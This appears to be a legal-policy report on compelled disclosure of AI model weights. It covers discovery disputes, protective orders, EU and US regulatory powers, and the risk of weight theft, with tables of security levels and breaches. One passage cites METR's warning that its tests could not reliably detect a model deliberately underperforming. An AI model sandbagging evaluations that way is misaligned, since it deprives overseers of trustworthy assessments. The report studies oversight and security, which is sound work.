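The studios' arrangement avoids the problems in the other two cases. The sworn list addresses the kind of disorder the artists complained about, and the separate storage prevents Midjourney's engineers from accidentally wiping the lawyers' work. But the studios' lawyers now have custody of Midjourney's entire image and video collection and must keep it secure.

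Plaintiffs have good reason to want evidence beyond a developer's own account of its training data. In September 2026, Meta told a court that it had identified all the magazines it used for training, and listed nine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said the likelihood that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

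Evidence is harder to get from a developer that isn't a defendant in the case. That same month, a judge refused to make OpenAI and Anthropic provide documents and testimony for three cases against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026).

### The ChatGPT logs

The newspapers and authors suing OpenAI also wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their work for users. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, even if users had asked it to delete them. She said it was too early to decide whether the order was proportional.

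Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that OpenAI's obligation to save new conversations ended that September. OpenAI still had to keep most of the conversations it had already saved, but not those from Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. A judge could order a developer to preserve old model weights in the same way.

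The dispute over disclosure took longer. According to OpenAI, the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted. In October OpenAI proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. Conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' work could still be relevant to fair use, OpenAI's main defence, which allows some copying without permission. She considered users' privacy and relied on three safeguards: the sample's small size relative to the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order.

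District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision in January 2026. OpenAI had argued that she should have chosen the least burdensome method, but Stein found no legal authority that required it, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. He also distinguished the logs from secret wiretaps, because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. OpenAI says it complied, with access controls meant to stop the *Times* from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant.

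Stein's ruling came less than three weeks before Ray's in *X Corp. v. Apple*. Ray expected a party to try less sensitive evidence first, while Stein saw no general duty to choose the least intrusive method. The facts explain some of the difference. The newspapers had shown that the logs mattered, and OpenAI had proposed the sample size itself. If OpenAI had run the searches, its opponents couldn't have checked what the searches missed. A developer resisting a demand for weights can cite Ray's ruling, but other judges may not agree with it.

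In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Those logs are probably better evidence of what the model would reproduce without the filter. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the same order covered parts of the company president's journal, and that Wang would explain her reasons later.

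### The one order that mentions weights

In June 2026, the court in the studios' case against Midjourney ordered the studios to produce documents "sufficient to show" their development or training of image and video generators for consumers that featured the works in dispute, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights" (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). Midjourney had asked how the studios themselves used and trained generative AI, partly to argue that such training was normal in the industry.

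That wording probably doesn't require the studios to hand over any weights. Lawyers use "sufficient to show" to avoid producing everything on a subject, so a few records describing a model and its training should be enough. The judge also excluded tools that the studios didn't intend for consumers.

Copyright plaintiffs have had little need for weights so far, because they can get most of their answers from the training data and the logs. A plaintiff who argued that the model itself is an illegal copy of a book would have a better reason to request the weights, but even then the most convincing evidence would be model output that reproduces the book's text.

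### Source-code protective orders and model weights

If a court ordered a developer to disclose weights, the lawyers would probably start from the protective orders they already use for source code. The *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025), which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued in lawsuits brought by authors, has one label for confidential material, a stricter one for material that only lawyers and approved experts may see, and another for extremely sensitive material that represents computer code. It is debatable whether weights qualify for the source-code label, because nobody writes them as code, so an order that covers weights should name them.

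The federal court in Northern California publishes a model protective order for cases with highly sensitive evidence. The table lists the terms that this order and similar ones typically set for source code.

| Clause | Usual terms for source code | Does it work for weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of reviewers | The owner learns each expert's employer and recent clients, and can object in advance | Yes, but it should also cover the expert's security |
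| Isolated computer | Reviewers read the code in a secure room, on a computer with no network connection | Partly: isolation helps, but an ordinary computer can't run the model |
| No copying | Reviewers may not transfer code to any drive or device | Yes, and it matters more |
| Printing | Reviewers get paper copies only of passages they need for filings or testimony | No |
| Notes | Reviewers may take notes but not copy out the code | No, because it doesn't cover the model's outputs |
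| Visitor log | Reviewers' lawyers record everyone who has inspected the code | Partly: it misses what people do on the machine |
| Later work | Reviewers may not help to patent related technology for about two years, and some orders also bar work on competing products | Partly: it protects ideas, not the file |
| End of the case | Everyone returns or destroys their copies | Partly: nobody can easily verify it |

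The limits on printing and notes suit secrets that a reviewer can learn by reading and give away on a few sheets of paper, so they are a poor fit for model weights. Printed at 500 numbers to a page, a trillion-parameter model would fill two billion pages, and an expert who read them all still wouldn't know how the model answers a question.

The expert has to run the model, which a laptop in a law office can't do. Weights that take up two terabytes need at least ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, usually spread across more than one server. The inspection would probably have to take place in a data centre, and the "no network" clause would have to let those servers communicate with each other but with nothing else. The same weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, so the ban on copying to devices matters even more than it does for code.

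Running the model during review produces outputs that the usual protective order clauses don't cover. An expert who saved enough of these outputs could use them to train another model to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. A protective order for weights should therefore limit how much output reviewers can take away, and the review machine should record every command and file transfer.

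The developer shouldn't be free to read the record of an expert's tests, because the expert's questions reveal the other side's strategy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had a similar concern in *Kadrey*, where Meta wanted to limit the authors to five paper copies of its source code and make them ask Meta for more. The court rejected the limit because it could involve Meta in the authors' work with their experts, and because it was unnecessary when the authors already had to record who inspected the code and lock up the printouts. A neutral third party could hold the record of an expert's tests and open it only if someone suspected a theft.

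A ban on reviewers' later work makes sense for source code because a programmer can remember a method and use it in a new job. Nobody can memorise a frontier model's weights. The ban would still protect what reviewers learn about the model's design, but it wouldn't deter someone who planned to steal the weights.

Approving reviewers in advance is more useful, although it can leave a party short of experts. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the artists who sued said they had trouble finding a qualified machine learning expert willing to testify. They also couldn't show highly confidential material to Dr. Zhao, an academic who had released tools meant to disrupt the defendants' products, because the judge upheld a ruling that treated him as a competitor. He could still help the artists in other ways. The ruling is understandable,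 but people who know how to attack or disrupt AI models are often best able to examine them.

Since 2026, some protective orders have also restricted the use of AI tools, which lawyers may want to use when they have 100 terabytes of training data to review. A court in Colorado required that any AI tool used on confidential material be covered by a contract that forbids training on the material and allows its deletion. A court in Kansas barred publicly accessible tools for all discovery material, partly because data is practically impossible to retrieve once it has become part of a model, according to Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery*. These clauses are useful for protecting training data because a reviewer who pasted it into an ordinary chatbot might be giving it to a rival developer.

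Lawyers also have to be careful about what they attach to their filings, because even sealed exhibits normally go into the federal courts' electronic filing system, which hackers breached in 2025.

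## Testing whether a demand can lawfully reach model weights

A demand for model weights is open to challenge if it fails any of five tests: the law's wording must cover the file, the authority must be able to reach the developer and its servers, the demand must be relevant and proportionate, property or speech rights must not limit it, and no other law may forbid the developer from complying. No court is known to have applied these tests to a frontier model, so the best guides are older cases about salt, cement, pesticides and encryption.

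### Do the words cover a file of weights?

Rule 34 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has the clearest wording. It allows a party to a lawsuit to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronically stored information. That plainly includes a file of weights, so a developer fighting a discovery request has to find grounds other than the rule's scope.

Regulators' powers use vaguer words, such as "information", which could describe any file. Courts will probably read the word more narrowly if the same law has a separate power to examine the item itself. Article 91 of the AI Act, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, covers a developer's documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. If that included weights, the Commission could use Article 91 to avoid the conditions on its separate power to examine models under Article 92.

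In some laws, the term "records" fits weights better. EU competition inspectors can examine business records in any medium, so it doesn't matter that weights are digital. But a record usually describes something that happened, and weights are closer to a machine in a factory. The same doubt applies to the FTC's power over "documentary material". Its power over "tangible things" would cover a hard drive more easily than the file on it.

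Weights are, strictly speaking, the numbers an algorithm uses rather than the algorithm itself. But in a neural network, the code may be short and generic, while the weights determine what the system does. A power over algorithms that excluded weights would be nearly useless against a ranking system built on a large model. EU courts rely heavily on a law's purpose when interpreting it, so they would probably read "algorithm" in the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act to include weights.

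Section 705 of the Defense Production Act mentions "property", which is broad enough to cover model weights. It is harder to establish that a demand for them fits the Act's purpose. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, agrees with other critics of President Biden's reporting rules that the Act exists to secure the supply of goods. On that reading, officials couldn't use it to demand weights for a general safety check. This objection is weaker if officials are studying what the AI industry could contribute to defence, which section 705 allows.

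### Whether the EU could add weights by regulation

Article 92 of the AI Act allows access through "technical means and tools, including source code", but weights appear only in the 2026 implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted itself. Under the EU treaties, an implementing act can fill in the details of a law but can't add to it.

The European Commission's *Implementing acts under Article 19 of the EURES Regulation* (2018), a set of slides about the EU's job-vacancy network, states that an implementing act "cannot add anything to the basic act". Industry groups made similar arguments when the Commission consulted on its draft in spring 2026. BSA (2026), which represents software companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that the draft went "considerably further" than Article 92 and asked the Commission to remove third-party access to weights. CCIA Europe (2026), another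 industry association, called the access "unlimited" and "clearly disproportionate".

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, took the opposite view. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) argued that the draft only clarified what "technical means and tools" included, and that this clarification would reduce the risk of long legal battles.

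A case about the same job-vacancy network favours the Commission. An EU law required member states to designate "specialist services" to help match workers with vacancies across borders. The Commission's implementing decision opened the network to private employment agencies, and the European Parliament sued, arguing that the law meant public bodies. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice confirmed that an implementing act may not amend or supplement a law, even in its non-essential elements. But it found that nothing in the law reserved the work for public bodies, so admitting private agencies only added detail. It also rejected the Parliament's other objections.

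Article 92 of the EU AI Act doesn't limit the Commission to source code. The word "including" introduces source code as an example, and weights are part of the model that the Commission may examine. The best counterargument is that the Act mentions weights explicitly elsewhere, so their omission from Article 92 may be deliberate. Article 53, for example, exempts some open-source developers from certain duties if they publish their models' "parameters, including the weights". Still, the Commission would probably win a dispute over access to weights on the developer's servers. It would have a weaker case for demanding a copy, because delivering the file is a transfer rather than a means of access.

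The European Commission kept weights in the final regulation but tied access to the evaluation's objectives. The deadline for challenging the regulation directly has passed, but a developer that receives an access decision can still argue that the regulation is invalid.

### Developers and servers abroad

The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Storing the weights outside Europe probably doesn't protect them from a demand. In April 2024 the Commission inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for employees' mailboxes that were stored in China. Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand, arguing partly that Chinese law prevented it from complying. The court's president refused in August 2024, and Nuctech lost its appeal the next year. These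 rulings only concerned temporary relief, but they suggest that EU judges won't let a company avoid an investigation by storing its files abroad.

The Commission can enforce a demand against an American developer by fining it or restricting its model in Europe, but Commission officials can't enter a data centre in Texas without permission. A developer willing to give up the European market could still refuse to comply.

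American courts ask whether a company has "possession, custody, or control" of the material demanded. A Californian developer would have to produce weights it kept on rented servers in Norway. A foreign developer with no American staff or assets would be much harder to compel.

In British law, whether a demand can reach material held abroad depends more on the particular statute. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office couldn't make KBR, an American engineering company, produce documents held abroad, because Parliament hadn't clearly given it that power. The Competition and Markets Authority's digital markets powers avoid this problem because Parliament expressly extended the authority's information notices to material stored outside the UK.

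Police searches have a more limited reach. French investigators can use a computer they find on the premises to search data stored elsewhere in France. If they know the data is abroad, they must follow France's international agreements. The main treaty on cybercrime allows direct access to private data in another member country only with the consent of someone entitled to give it. So finding an employee's password in X's Paris office probably wouldn't entitle the police to download a model from the United States.

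### Relevance, necessity and proportionality

American courts rarely refuse to enforce a regulator's demand for evidence. In *Oklahoma Press* (1946), a newspaper publisher resisted a subpoena for records showing whether it complied with wage and hour law. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, if it applied at all, protected the company only from demands that were too vague or broad, as long as the agency had legal authority and the records were relevant. The agency didn't need probable cause, the evidence of wrongdoing that police need for a search warrant.

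Four years later, Morton Salt challenged an FTC order to report on how it was complying with an earlier ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order and set out a test that courts still use. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be "reasonably relevant". According to Mass Legal Services' summary of a later case, *U.S. V. Comley*, a court deciding whether to enforce a subpoena checks only conditions like these.

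None of these conditions requires the agency to show that it couldn't get the information in a less intrusive way. The FTC could plausibly call a model's weights relevant if it suspected the developer of lying about what the model could do. The judge in *X Corp. v. Apple* wanted a party to try less sensitive evidence first, but he was applying the rules for lawsuits, which require proportionality.

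Still, the subpoena cases were about paper records, and copying a payroll book didn't endanger anyone. *Oklahoma Press* also requires that the disclosure not be "unreasonable". A developer could argue that demanding a copy of its weights is unreasonable if officials could run the same tests on its servers. This is a good argument, but no court is known to have accepted it.

In *Morton Salt*, the Court said that a company should have made reasonable efforts to agree on reasonable conditions with the agency before calling an order excessive, and Morton Salt hadn't tried. A developer should therefore make the agency a specific written offer of supervised access before going to court, even if it expects the agency to refuse.

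EU courts demand more of the regulator. In competition cases, the Commission may request only necessary information, which means it must have reasonable grounds to think the information will help it determine whether the suspected breach occurred. It must also explain what it suspects. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a huge questionnaire sent to HeidelbergCement and other cement makers because the Commission's explanation was too vague and generic. The Commission had already been investigating for more than two years when it sent the questionnaire, so it could have been more precise. The European Commission's text of Article 92 likewise requires an access request to state its purpose and reasons.

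Meta brought the most useful case on proportionality. In 2020 the Commission ordered it to hand over internal documents containing any of a long list of search terms, some as ordinary as "for free". Meta objected that the search would turn up irrelevant and highly personal material, such as employees' medical details. The president of the General Court ordered the two sides to put the sensitive documents in a virtual data room, where a few officials could examine them with Meta's lawyers present. Only relevant documents would go on the Commission's file. The court dismissed Meta's challenge in 2023, in part because the data room protected employees' privacy, and Meta appealed.

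The court let the Commission see the sensitive documents but restricted how it could view them, and a judge could do the same with weights. The AI Act's "strictly necessary" test is stricter than the one in competition law. CCIA Europe goes too far in inferring from it that access to a model should be a last resort, because an investigation of systemic risk doesn't have to start with an information request.

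BSA argues that the AI Office could meet all its objectives through controlled interfaces, joint testing or secure computing environments. It also notes that the EU's code of practice doesn't require developers to give outside evaluators the weights. Uuk replies that testing through an interface can miss serious risks, and cites an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a testing organisation. METR had warned that its tests could not reliably detect when a model was deliberately underperforming.

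Uuk's evidence is a good reason to let evaluators look inside a model, but they can do that on the developer's servers. The EU test would therefore probably let the Commission demand supervised access to the weights, but not a copy. The Commission could still justify demanding a copy if, for example, the developer had already tampered with an evaluation.

### Property and speech

The Fifth Amendment requires the American government to pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected that the Environmental Protection Agency could publish the company's research and use it when assessing competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so disclosing them can be a taking. Whether a disclosure was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality,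 so Monsanto could reasonably rely on it. After 1978 the company knew that the agency might disclose its data, and it submitted them anyway to get permission to sell its products.

Governments can't always impose such a bargain. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed officials to publish the lists. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked the law as an unconstitutional taking. In 2015, the Supreme Court refused to extend *Monsanto* to a programme that made farmers give part of their raisin crop to the government. The Court said that selling raisins, unlike selling dangerous pesticides, was not a special government benefit.

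If Congress made disclosing weights a condition of sale, as the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would, a court would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like a pesticide or a raisin. The government would have a decent argument that it is more like a pesticide, given the risks the government wants to test for. In both trade secret cases, the threat came from publishing the secrets or using them to help competitors. A confidential safety test does neither, so it probably isn't a taking.

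A leak from a government laboratory would destroy the secret's value, but it might not be a taking either. Courts usually require the loss to be an intended or predictable result of official action, and theft by a foreign hacker may be neither. Even if the developer won, it would normally get money rather than an order stopping the demand. Takings law is therefore more useful for insisting on confidentiality than for withholding the weights from the government.

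BSA points out that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects weights. But the directive expressly preserves laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities for their official duties. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects property, but it allows proportionate limits in the public interest, so the previous test applies here too.

A developer might also argue that its model is speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model, but not its weights. Its main precedent is *Bernstein*, in which a mathematician challenged the licence he needed to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that his source code was protected as a way for people to exchange ideas, but it did not extend that protection to object code, which only a machine reads.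 Two other appeals courts later held that code can be protected speech, but allowed the government to regulate what the code does.

Mark and Scher argue that weights are like object code because engineers don't discuss trillions of parameters one by one. The opposing argument is that a language model's whole function is to produce expression, so its working parts can't be separated from its expressive ones. The first view seems more likely to persuade a judge, though *Bernstein* binds no court and the Supreme Court hasn't decided the question.

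The distinction matters less here because Mark and Scher are writing about laws that would stop a developer from releasing a model, whereas a regulator that demands weights in confidence doesn't stop anyone from publishing. Even clearly protected speakers have to comply with ordinary investigations. As MTSU's *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* recounts, the publisher in that case invoked freedom of the press and lost.

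Courts do limit what agencies can demand, however. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state attorney general their largest donors' names. The state rarely used the lists in its investigations and could have requested them when needed. It had also accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. The decision protects people's freedom to associate privately, so it would be more relevant to a demand for users' conversations than to one for weights. But it shows that judges notice when an agency collects sensitive material it doesn't need.

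### Laws that forbid compliance

An American developer that sends its weights to Brussels is exporting them. After Commerce lifted the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, it was not known to be enforcing any rule specific to model weights that would prevent such an export. But the department can impose a new licence requirement on a single company by letter, with little warning. A broad control could also forbid supervised access, as the June controls did.

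An American ban might not excuse the developer in Europe, because the *Nuctech* rulings suggest that a company operating in the EU can't escape an EU demand simply by citing another country's law. Similarly, the US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that a French law against giving evidence to foreign courts didn't prevent an American judge from ordering a company to hand evidence over. The judge should weigh factors such as how important the evidence is, where it is and whether it can be obtained another way.

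That French law, known as the blocking statute, is still in force and could affect an American demand on Mistral. China's Data Security Law likewise forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without permission. A developer facing such a conflict should apply for permission immediately and tell the authorities in both countries. This won't remove the conflict, but it makes a refusal look much less like an excuse.

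Trade agreements limit when governments can demand source code, but they don't normally prevent a demand in a single investigation. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) prohibits governments from requiring access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling software. Regulators and courts can demand source code for a specific investigation or case if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The Pacific trade pact known as CPTPP, whose members include Britain, Canada and Japan, has a similar ban for mass-market software. It has no equivalent exception for investigators, although members can rely on the agreement's general exceptions. Neither ban would normally apply to a demand in a single investigation anyway, because such a demand isn't usually a condition of sale.

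Neither agreement binds the EU, and the United States isn't a member of CPTPP, so an American developer can't rely on these clauses against the European Commission or the CMA. Only governments can enforce the clauses, and only against other governments. In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for a similar clause in World Trade Organization talks, saying it wanted room to regulate large technology companies.

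The trade clauses also don't mention weights. A developer could argue that weights are a modern form of source code, but that argument would work against it in Europe, where Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to demand source code. BSA warns that if the EU compels access to weights, countries with weaker security or hostile intentions will make similar demands. That is a serious concern, but the trade clauses probably don't address it.

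### Verdicts by kind of power

The table applies all five tests to an American developer whose model is on sale but whose weights are secret. It assumes a genuine investigation and no export ban. High confidence means the wording of the law or decided cases largely settle the question, medium means the better arguments are mostly on one side, and low means a court could easily decide the other way.

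| Power | An answer | Access on the developer's systems | A copy of the weights | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes (high) | Probably (medium) | Probably not (medium) | Whether a copy is "strictly necessary" |
| EU competition law (Regulation 1/2003) | Yes (high) | Possibly (low) | Probably not (low) | Whether weights are a "record" |
| Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act | Yes (high) | Probably (medium) | Probably not (low) | Whether "algorithms" includes weights |
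| CMA digital markets powers | Yes (high) | Yes, through a required test (medium) | Only with a warrant (medium) | Whether the files are within reach of a British search |
| GDPR | Yes (high) | Probably (medium) | Probably not (low) | Whether the authority needs more than queries and documents |
| Financial supervision | Yes, through the supervised firm (high) | Rarely (medium) | No (medium) | The developer usually isn't supervised |
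| FTC civil investigative demand | Yes (high) | Possibly (low) | Possibly (low) | Whether weights are "documentary material" |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Yes (medium) | Possibly (low) | Probably not (low) | Whether the inquiry serves the Act's purpose |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Not its purpose (high) | Yes, to a service already on sale (medium) | Probably not (low) | Whether a copy is a new product |
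| Discovery in an American lawsuit | Yes (high) | Yes, if the weights are relevant (medium) | Rarely (medium) | Proportionality |

The FTC is the only regulator in the table with the same verdict for access and for a copy, because its statute covers both if weights count as documentary material. In that case, the developer would have to argue that demanding a copy is unreasonable.

### How a developer contests a demand

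In the United States, the developer usually keeps the weights while it contests a regulator's demand, because only a court can enforce it. Asking the FTC to narrow or withdraw a civil investigative demand also pauses the deadline. If a judge orders production, the developer should ask for a stay of the order before appealing.

Handing over model weights doesn't necessarily end an appeal against the demand. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the Church of Scientology could keep contesting a tax summons for recordings after investigators had received them, because a court could still order the government to return or destroy its copies. Such an order would be a poor remedy for weights.

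A party to a lawsuit has fewer opportunities to challenge a demand. It can ask the district judge to review a magistrate judge's order, but it usually can't appeal a discovery order before the case ends unless it disobeys and risks contempt. A developer in this position should put most of its effort into the protective order, which the judge can tighten at any time.

European procedure is harder on the developer. The developer has two months to ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision, but the decision remains in force in the meantime. To have it suspended, the developer must show that it has a plausible case, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the Commission's. The court's president can suspend the decision immediately while considering the request.

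A demand for weights is a good candidate for suspension because a leak can't be undone. But the Commission will reply that its officials must keep secrets, and the court may not presume that they will fail to. The developer therefore needs specific evidence of risk, such as proof that an expert's computer doesn't meet the developer's own security standard. It should also propose a temporary arrangement like Meta's data room, with the model running on the developer's servers, because a judge is more likely to restrict an investigation than to stop it.

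If the developer wins after the Commission has received a copy, the Commission can't use the evidence against the developer, but its officials will still know what they learned. In any forum, the developer should preserve the disputed version of the model and record its hash while the case continues. Otherwise it might be accused of destroying evidence even if it wins the dispute over the copy.

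## Estimating the risk of theft and leakage once a copy leaves the developer

A developer that asks a court to suspend a demand for its weights must show that handing over a copy would be dangerous. Nobody can measure that danger exactly, because nobody publishes how often thieves try to steal frontier models or how often they succeed. Better evidence exists on who would want a copy, how well developers protect their own copies, and how often public bodies have lost confidential information belonging to others.

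### Who might take a copy

Foreign intelligence services are the most capable thieves. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting former American intelligence staff to counter them. An intelligence service can wait years, and it can get in without using the internet by bribing or threatening an official, getting its own candidate hired, or tampering with equipment before delivery.

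Criminals could sell stolen weights or demand money not to publish them. They tend to look for easy targets, so they may prefer a regulator's office network or an expert's laptop to a developer's data centre. Insiders don't need to break in. Contractors, such as the company that maintains a regulator's servers, may have nearly as much access as the regulator's staff and less supervision.

A rival company would gain a lot commercially from a copy, but it can get part of the benefit through distillation, which requires only querying the model. In September 2026, three American security agencies warned that AI companies based in China were distilling American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

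Copies can also leak by accident. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists the risks of letting outside testers examine models. Besides deliberate theft, these include accidental exposure and "access persistence", such as an expert's login that still works months after the job ends. The study excludes regulators, but a regulator's experts could easily make the same mistakes.

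The American research institute RAND (2024) compiled the most detailed list of ways to steal weights, with 38 routes in nine groups, ranging from hacking and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. One route is through "additional (less secure) copies", which let a thief avoid the developer's defences. An authority that takes a copy opens this route unless it protects the file at least as well as the developer does.

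### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels according to which attackers each level would probably stop. The table lists a small selection of the measures, and each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
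| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

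RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It presented the levels as a guide rather than a formal standard. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that made the theft a top priority. Some specialists would therefore dispute a regulator's claim to meet SL4, even if it had installed every measure on the list.

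A group of security specialists, including staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, has since begun turning RAND's top security level, SL5, into a standard. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Developers would keep weights in enclosed networks that run only approved code and physically limit how much data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they concentrate on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. The draft doesn't replace RAND's four lower levels.

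RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the approach to "algorithmic insights", the methods and design knowledge that make models better. It lists 44 routes for stealing them and proposes a separate set of five levels. Someone can pass on such an insight in a short conversation or pick it up by glancing at a screen. An investigator who reads source code or technical documents under a legal demand can therefore leak what they contain without taking a copy.

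### The levels developers reach

In December 2026, the *Financial Times* cited two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI and Anthropic were "at or just below" SL3 (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). If the two people are right, the leading American developers can keep out most criminals but not a determined government.

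Developers' own statements are mostly vaguer. Anthropic promises to maintain a set of protections called ASL-3, which resemble SL3. RAND expects an SL3 system to be able to stop insiders, but since May 2025 Anthropic's security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats it covers (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that security roughly in line with SL4 would probably be necessary for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company thinks it might fall behind if it accepted burdensome limits that its competitors ignored, and that this would be bad for safety. Google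 DeepMind's 2025 framework also recommended security levels of up to about SL4 without firmly promising to meet them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers have made no public security commitments at all.

A developer that resists a demand by citing the authority's poor security should therefore expect questions about its own. The judge could ask both sides to state in confidence which security level they meet and who checked this.

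### What public bodies and developers have lost

The table compares some known breaches. "Not public" means that no reliable figure has come out.

| Holder | What someone reached | When | How long it went unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Companies' documents on covid vaccines | 2020 | Reportedly more than a month |
| US federal courts | Sealed filings, according to press reports | 2020 and 2025 | Not public |
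| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator | About 150,000 emails | June 2023 to February 2025 | About 20 months |
| Dutch Data Protection Authority | Staff names, work email addresses and phone numbers | January 2026 | Not public |
| Google | More than 1,000 confidential files | From May 2022 | About 19 months |
| OpenAI | Internal messages about its technology | 2023 | Not public |
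| Microsoft | Emails, including those of senior executives | November 2023 to January 2024 | About seven weeks |
| Anthropic | Use of the Mythos Preview model | April 2026 | Not public |

The European Medicines Agency is probably the closest comparison to a regulator holding weights, because companies had to give it commercially valuable secrets to get their vaccines approved. Hackers took documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted, and some of the documents later appeared online. The agency said someone had altered some of the leaked correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines.

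Intruders got into the OCC's email through an administrator's account and read the mail of about 100 officials. Some of the emails discussed the financial condition of banks the OCC supervises. After the OCC disclosed the breach, some large banks reportedly stopped or limited the information they sent it electronically. Developers could react the same way, so a breach could also leave a regulator with less evidence in later cases.

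After the 2020 attack on their filing system, American courts told lawyers to file highly sensitive documents on paper or on a secure device, and stored them on computers without a network connection. But in 2025 hackers broke into the system again, reportedly through weaknesses that officials had known about for five years. Counting the SEC's EDGAR breach, at least three American public bodies have lost confidential material of the kind they regularly demand from others.

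Developers haven't done obviously better. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. As far as is known, the group could use the model but didn't get its weights. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI.

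These cases can't show whether public bodies or developers are safer overall. Both hide some of their breaches, and most of the losses were of emails and documents on ordinary office systems, where neither a developer nor a sensible regulator would keep weights. Public bodies also vary widely in how well they protect files. A nuclear weapons laboratory with a classified network may protect a file better than any AI company, while a small competition authority almost certainly can't. Even heavy spending on security doesn't guarantee protection, since American intelligence agencies have lost some of their own hacking tools.

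No confirmed theft of a closed model's weights had become public by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That is only mildly reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The two best-known leaks of model weights both came from outsiders to whom the developer had given a copy. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

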